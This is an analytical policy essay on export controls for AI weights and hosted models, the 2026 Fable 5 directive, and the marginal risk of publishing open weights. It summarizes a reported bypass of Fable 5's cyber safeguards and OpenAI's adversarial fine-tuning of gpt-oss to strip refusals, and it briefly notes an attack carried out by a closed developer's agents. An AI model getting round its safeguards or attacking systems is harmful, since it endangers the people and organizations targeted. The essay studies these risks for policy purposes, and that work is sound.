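In January 2025 BIS treated weights as technology. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, limited exports of advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm King & Spalding said that the control excluded open-weight models and any closed model whose training took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The number of operations is a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be, and a developer can calculate it without testing the model. The control also applied to some weights produced abroad with American chips.

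The rule excluded open weights on the same logic as the exemption for published software. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain weights once they are public. The rule would therefore have protected secret weights against export or theft without affecting developers that chose to publish theirs.

The control never took practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The formal rescission came 18 months later, when a new rule removed the entry for weights (4E091 on the control list) on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting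 GPU Remote Access* (2026). For most of that time, the regulations still classified some weights as controlled technology, but nobody had to comply.

### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and kept the weights private. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, while only selected organizations could use Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter that required a license for any export of either model. The requirement covered use by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users'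 nationalities quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The public evidence does not settle which side was right.

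The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a license without making a general rule. BIS had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review points out that this regulation is an odd basis for restricting foreigners from every country.

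### Whether using a hosted model is an export

People abroad who use a hosted model gain access to a capability without possessing the technology, as Reddie puts it. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have wanted to control:

- **The weights** fit the export rules best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the file.
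- **The outputs** might count as technology if they contain information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the running model** is the broadest target, and it is the one that Anthropic's description of the letter suggests.

The theory about outputs avoids the problem that users never receive the weights, since the provider does send them answers. It also fits the hazard better, because an answer may be the dangerous information that a foreign attacker lacks. But the letter required a license for the models themselves and did not name any controlled items that the answers would help someone develop or use. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein argues that blocking all of them would make sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest.

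Treating access itself as an export conflicts with BIS's earlier position. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that neither briefly seeing an item nor merely having potential access to it necessarily releases the technology in it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

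Loveless (2026) sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always applied to software and other intangible technology, and they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as a leading AI model. A foreign intelligence service that can use a model to find software flaws may not care whether it owns a copy.

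The government could also argue that access lets foreigners rebuild the model through distillation. The Harvard Law Review replies that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers one either. This is a good argument for legal consistency, but the practical comparison is weaker, because Anthropic has alleged that Chinese companies collected millions of Claude's answers to improve their own models. Distillation on that scale takes very many requests from a few customers, however, so a limit on volume would address it better than a ban on every foreign user.

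The exemption for published software, which the Harvard Law Review calls plausible, offers Anthropic little help because millions of people could use Fable 5 but none could copy it. The sanctions law's exemption for informational materials may fit better, since it could apply to what the model writes. The government did not use sanctions law for the directive. It already uses that law to keep some cloud services from Russia, but to use it here, the government would have to explain why a chatbot's answers are not informational materials.

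### How access returned

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company, sued to overturn the directive. Its software developers in Canada had lost access to the models they worked with, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. The company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority and that the models were informational materials.

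Three days later, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It let a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, but it did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June a third letter removed the license requirement for both models, and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its statement that Anthropic no longer needed a license even for deemed exports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

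The restriction lasted 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful. Commerce never formally gave up its claim that using a hosted model can be an export. Mayer Brown warned that under a broad interpretation of the June letter, any company that sells AI services to foreigners might need a license. Under a narrower interpretation, Commerce was concerned only about what these two models could do in cyberattacks.

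BIS (2026) presented its November 2026 rule as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule requires a license to send such chips to a data center that provides more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Because the rule regulates the export of chips, BIS did not need to decide whether a remote user receives anything, and the question remains open.

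The rule does affect hosted models indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also counts computing used by a customer outside those countries who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A chip exporter may therefore have to find out what its customers' customers do. This could make a model hard to access even if no one classifies it.

### What a government can restrict under each classification

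The table shows what the cases and export rules allow. Weights could fall into more than one row, depending on what the developer does with them and which court hears the case.

| Classification | What the government can restrict | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Distribution, because of what the file does | The rule must pass intermediate scrutiny and must not aim at ideas |
| Purely functional code | Distribution, much as it restricts devices | The First Amendment does not apply, but the law must define the banned files clearly enough |
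| Published software | Nothing through the ordinary export rules | Other laws still apply, such as New Jersey's law on gun files |
| Unpublished technology | Sending it abroad or giving it to a foreign national in the United States | BIS must list the item or notify the company |
| Object code | Sending it abroad | Giving it to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export |
| Hosted service | Nothing through the export rules under BIS's advisory opinions; all use by foreigners under the June letter | No court appears to have decided which position is correct |

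Before a developer publishes model weights, the government can treat the file as technology and stop the developer from sending it abroad. After publication, the export rules generally no longer apply to the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce risk, but only if they are applied at the right points. Chips are one such point, because people need hardware to train and run the largest models.

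A government that wanted to prevent publication itself could require a license beforehand, as the encryption rules did, but the professors' lawsuits show how quickly that leads to a First Amendment challenge. It could also ban files by function, as New Jersey did. The Third Circuit rejected the argument that New Jersey's law was too vague, partly because the law covers a narrow kind of file with a specific use. It applies to a file that can program a printer to make a gun, whatever else the file can do.

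The same wording would not work well for weights, because a law against any model that "may be used" to attack computer networks could cover almost every model that writes programs. Legislators would have to set a level of capability and choose how to measure it. The 2025 rule used the amount of computation in training, which is easier to determine but only a rough guide to what a model can do, especially after others have modified it.

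## The questions asked before publication, asked of a model

A developer that is legally free to publish a model still has to decide whether to do so, a decision researchers have long faced about their findings. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people who want to stop them. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out accidents, arms races and the ordinary benefits of open science, so a finding that gives more help to misusers may still be worth publishing.

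Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to the argument over GPT-2. OpenAI had called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding back the weights was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published it so that others could study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that computer security is an unusually favorable case for publication, because someone who learns of a software flaw can often fix it within weeks.

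### Whether attackers would have it anyway

Publication helps attackers little if they would have the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, get it from other attackers, or read it when another research group publishes.

Whether other people could discover a finding independently depends mostly on their expertise, but whether they could train a similar model depends more on money, because few of the engineers with the skill to do it can pay for the computing. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expected published weights to be especially useful to people who couldn't afford the training.

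The people who gain most from a publication are in what has been called a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight mainly helps capable researchers who would not have reached it themselves, while a finished exploit program widens the zone to include script kiddies. Weights that are easy to run widen it further, because a beginner can use them and a skilled group without a training budget can build on them. Those left outside are mainly people who could train an equally good model and people who lack the hardware to run this one. Attackers can also share weights more easily than knowledge, because the recipient doesn't have to understand them.

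Researchers often defend a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them set this argument aside and consider which decision they would want the whole field to make, since every group could otherwise justify publishing by pointing to the others. One objection is that a developer that holds back while its rivals publish gives up the benefits and prevents no harm. Whether this is true depends on whether the rivals have something equivalent and how soon they would release it, and researchers can now measure both for AI models.

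### Whether attackers can absorb and apply it

The second factor in the attackers' favor is their capacity to absorb and apply the research, which includes the comprehension step. Shevlane and Dafoe divide it into three questions:

- **Will potential attackers read and understand the research?** Weights make this mostly irrelevant. A developer has to ask instead who can obtain the hardware, how easy the available software is to use and, if the output is advice, whether a novice could follow it. Uplift studies try to measure the last of these.
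- **Does the publication contain everything an attacker needs?** A paper almost never does. A model with suitable tools may come close for work on a computer, but not for work in a laboratory.
- **Can people turn defensive knowledge into offensive knowledge, or the reverse?** A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A model that finds software flaws can serve either side without any conversion.

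An author can make a paper less useful to attackers by leaving out details, but a developer can't do much of this with weights, for the reasons Shevlane later gave in his work on hosted models. The answers to all three questions can also change after release. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. People who couldn't run a capable model one year may be able to run an equally capable one the next.

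### Whether defenders can find and spread a fix

Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, enough of them work on the problem, a good solution exists and people adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe found that the last two conditions vary most between fields. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Airports have no cheap, effective defense against drones. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for every affected building to stop using master keys.

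AI misuse may be hard to fix because it often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice to trick a company over the telephone. Recognizing people by their voices is useful, and no software update can stop everyone from doing it. Software that detects synthetic voices would have to monitor calls, would sometimes flag real people and might cost too much to deploy. Detectors can also help attackers. When Grover's developers used a detector to remove the articles it could recognize, the ones that remained were harder to detect.

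Models have since become good at attacking software too. Defenders have better prospects there because programmers can repair a flaw, but repairs take time to reach users. In a report dated 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already learn about a flaw by studying its repair, but a model can now do that work. Software companies can respond by shipping repairs sooner after they publish the code, which would help against every such model.

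The developer of a general-purpose model has to ask these questions separately about each kind of misuse, because the answers may favor publication for browser exploits but not for voice fraud or biology. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They did not estimate the fraction.

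### Marginal risk in numbers

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible. A simple formula for it is:

**marginal risk = people with intent × change in their chance of success × severity**

The chance of success changes by different amounts for different people, so it helps to calculate each group separately. This table uses invented numbers for one kind of fraud over one year to compare a technical paper with the weights of a model that can carry out most of the work.

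| Group | People with intent | Chance of success now | After the paper | After the weights | Extra successes, paper | Extra successes, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 40% | 42% | 45% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Some skill | 90 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 9 | 13.5 |
| No skill | 900 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 9.2 | 32 |

If each success costs its victims $100,000, the marginal risk is $920,000 for the paper and $3.2 million for the weights. The paper helps almost nobody outside the middle group. More than half of the weights' effect comes from people with no skill because there are so many of them, even though each person's chance of success stays very low.

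The formula leaves out the defenders. In this example, 9.4 attempts would have succeeded without either publication, and 41.4 would succeed after the release of the weights. Defenders would have to stop 77 percent of these to bring the total back to 9.4, compared with 49 percent after the paper. Anyone who claims that a release helps defenders more than attackers is in effect claiming that defenders can do this.

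It also treats the number of people with intent as fixed. An easy tool may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, as Ovadya and Whittlestone expected of their product hazards. If the number of unskilled people who try doubled, the 900 newcomers would add another 18.9 successes.

If the possible harm is severe enough, a model can be dangerous even when few people would misuse it and it helps each of them only slightly. Suppose that five people in the world want to start a pandemic, that a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that a pandemic would kill 10 million people. The model then adds 5,000 expected deaths. A laboratory trial of ordinary size could not detect such a small change in the chance of success.

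In practice nobody knows these inputs well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that evaluators should at least state which threat actors they have in mind before testing, and specify six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. It also warns that estimates of marginal risk can mislead because they need an agreed baseline. The baseline in the example was a world with no comparable model. If a similar open model had already raised the three groups' chances to 44, 18 and 1.8 percent, the new release would add only 4.6 successes, or $460,000.

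### How far open models trail closed ones

The argument that a capability is "available anyway" is a claim about that baseline. Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

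AISI compared models only on cyberattack skills and measured a gap of four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test one skill. On the simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier.

| Measurement | Subject | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
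| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend, partly because the two organizations use different tests. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but their confidence intervals overlap. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that Epoch and the US government test every model in the same simple setup instead of with the tool-use software that model was trained to use. AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

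Even so, the measurements are good enough to test the "available anyway" argument. The claim is close to true for a developer whose model is no better than the best open one. It is false for a company that publishes the best closed model, because no equivalent is available to download. Such a company can say at most that an equivalent will appear in roughly four to seven months, which reduces the marginal risk but doesn't eliminate it. With the invented figures above, publishing four months early would mean about 11 extra successful frauds, a third of the yearly 32.

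Releasing an open model can help some attackers even when stronger closed models exist. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably led the open-weight models on cyberattacks at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models, and the same was true of Kimi K3 a month later. Attackers could get more help from a stronger hosted model only if they got past the host's safeguards and monitoring, so the release of Kimi K3 gave some added capability to those who couldn't.

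AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had recorded. It warned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match those jumps equally fast.

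Small increments are a problem for any rule based on marginal risk. Among the open-weight models in Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2. Five later releases, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, raised the score to 145.8, 146.5, 148.2, 149.9 and 151.6, the last in April 2026. Each step was at most 3.6 points, much less than the width of the confidence intervals, so each developer could have said that its model added almost nothing to what was available. The steps added up to 9.4 points, more than the gap between open and closed models.

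The same thing happens in the invented example, where seven releases that each add 4.6 successes together do as much harm as one that adds 32. A developer can guard against this by comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any language model or with the models of a particular year. It can also set an absolute limit on capability that applies whatever competitors have published.

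### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can test a model before releasing it, whereas nobody can try out an idea on a sample of criminals before publishing it. Until 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. That rate is a poor guide to how the model will behave after other people retrain it.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined one with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made a version that almost never refused. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and gave it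 tools.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing its refusals and from web browsing.

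Further training in cyberattacks made little difference. The retrained model stayed below o3 on every test, and none of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the hardest set of hacking puzzles. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

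They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The study has several weaknesses, some of which the researchers list themselves:

- They may not have reached the true worst case. Their training data were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had partly filtered out of the original training.
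- They did not retrain the three rival open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those already were. This makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was.
- They used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an adversary could get by evading its safeguards. For people who can't evade them, the real baseline was lower and the marginal risk higher.
- Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins, and nobody measured what people could do with the retrained model.
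- OpenAI designed the test, ran most of it and made the decision that it informed.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if no single release clearly increased the risk. By then OpenAI was treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

A test like this can reveal a danger more reliably than it can rule one out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic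 hosts that model and could restrict it later, which a developer with the same uncertainty could not do after publishing a model's weights.

### Releases that nobody can undo, and theft

Publishing a finding is irreversible too, but a model can also become more capable after its weights are released, and its developer learns little about how people misuse it. CBS News reports that Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model can't see how many people intend harm or how likely they are to succeed, so it can't correct its estimate of the risk.

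A developer that is unsure about the risk can start with hosted access and publish the weights later. In the meantime, it can learn from its users, test the model with new tools and give defenders time to prepare. Waiting delays everyone who would have used the weights for something good. This harm is easy to underrate, because those people include researchers and small companies with no other way to adapt a model. But a delay of a few months does less lasting harm than a mistaken release, whose effects continue for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

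A thief who steals a model's weights can post them online without the developer's consent. The result is the same as if the developer had published them, except that the developer has had no chance to prepare a safer version or warn anyone. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion both leaked before their developers had published them. A thief who keeps the weights secret gives the capability to fewer people, but defenders get nothing from the theft and may not know it has happened.

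Hosting therefore carries part of the risk of publication. In the invented example, publishing the weights added $3.2 million in harm over a year. If a hosted model had a 10 percent chance of being stolen and posted online at the start of that year, the expected harm from theft would be $320,000, in addition to any misuse through the service. A developer that tests a model and decides it is too dangerous to publish has also learned how much it should spend on protecting the weights. A stolen closed model would also give attackers more new capability than the release of a typical open one, since the best closed models are months ahead of open ones.

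### The argument over open weights in 2026

These questions became a political dispute in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models. PPC Land cited reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's debut prompted the industry letter that Microsoft published on 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open models and thought the concern was reasonable after what had happened to Claude Fable 5.

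Microsoft and the other signatories argue that a ban would be the wrong response to the risks of open weights. Attackers already use advanced AI, they write, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also say that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders do not notice, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They compare open weights to open-source software, whose openness has often made it more secure.

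Shevlane and Dafoe warned against this comparison in 2020. Open-source software benefits from public inspection because programmers can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix. Outsiders can also find weaknesses in published weights, but anyone who prefers the unfixed version can keep it. The signatories' argument about defenders is stronger, at least in computer security, where the same model can find flaws for attackers and defenders. They also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This policy is workable for a hosted model, but a developer can no longer withdraw published weights by the time someone has demonstrated the harm.

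Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business from cheaper competitors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated one. Anthropic asked instead for powerful chips to be kept from authoritarian governments, an end to distillation on an industrial scale, and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei doubted that openness would generally help defenders. He feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

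Amodei's biology example fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account of when publication is dangerous, because the harm would be severe and the fix slow and costly. The best trial so far found that models gave novices no significant benefit in the laboratory, but it used models from 2025. Testing every capable model, as Amodei proposes, would reveal more than either side's general argument. The two sides would still face the hardest decision, which is what result should stop a release.

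The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticized Anthropic's other two requests. It found the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that had faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also noted that Anthropic sells its models to US government and defense customers, and argued that keeping capabilities from China may be sound American policy but is "not a safety argument". This criticism somewhat weakens the request about chips, which depends on who holds a capability, but not the case for testing, which would apply to American models too.

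Both sides used the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence, because safeguards on closed models had hindered the company's defenders, who turned to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* names GLM-5.2 as one of those models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated. He said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot, and that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities.

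The episode shows that defenders cannot always do with a hosted model what they could do with a downloaded one, which weakens any assessment that assumes they can. Publication may not have been the only remedy, since a host could approve trusted security teams in advance, as Anthropic did for selected companies with Mythos Preview. This would not help a small organization that had not been approved before an attack began. The attack itself came from a closed developer's agents, so keeping weights private had not prevented it.

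According to The Next Web, a new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly did not yet cover open-source models. If so, it left out the models for which a review before release would be worth more, since their developers can't correct a mistake afterward as developers of closed models can. The government would find it hard to review models from Chinese companies that have no reason to submit them, but CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, which suggests that such testing is possible without a formal requirement.

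Many of the leading open models come from China, so the claim that someone else will publish anyway depends partly on the Chinese government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not settled its policy. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights, but he also called for security and controllability. Because the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, Webster infers that it did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

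China gains attention, investment and foreign users from these releases. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would end them, because the authorities already monitor the domestic internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could. If the releases stopped, American developers could no longer assume that a Chinese company would soon publish an equivalent model, and releases that had looked harmless by comparison would add more risk.
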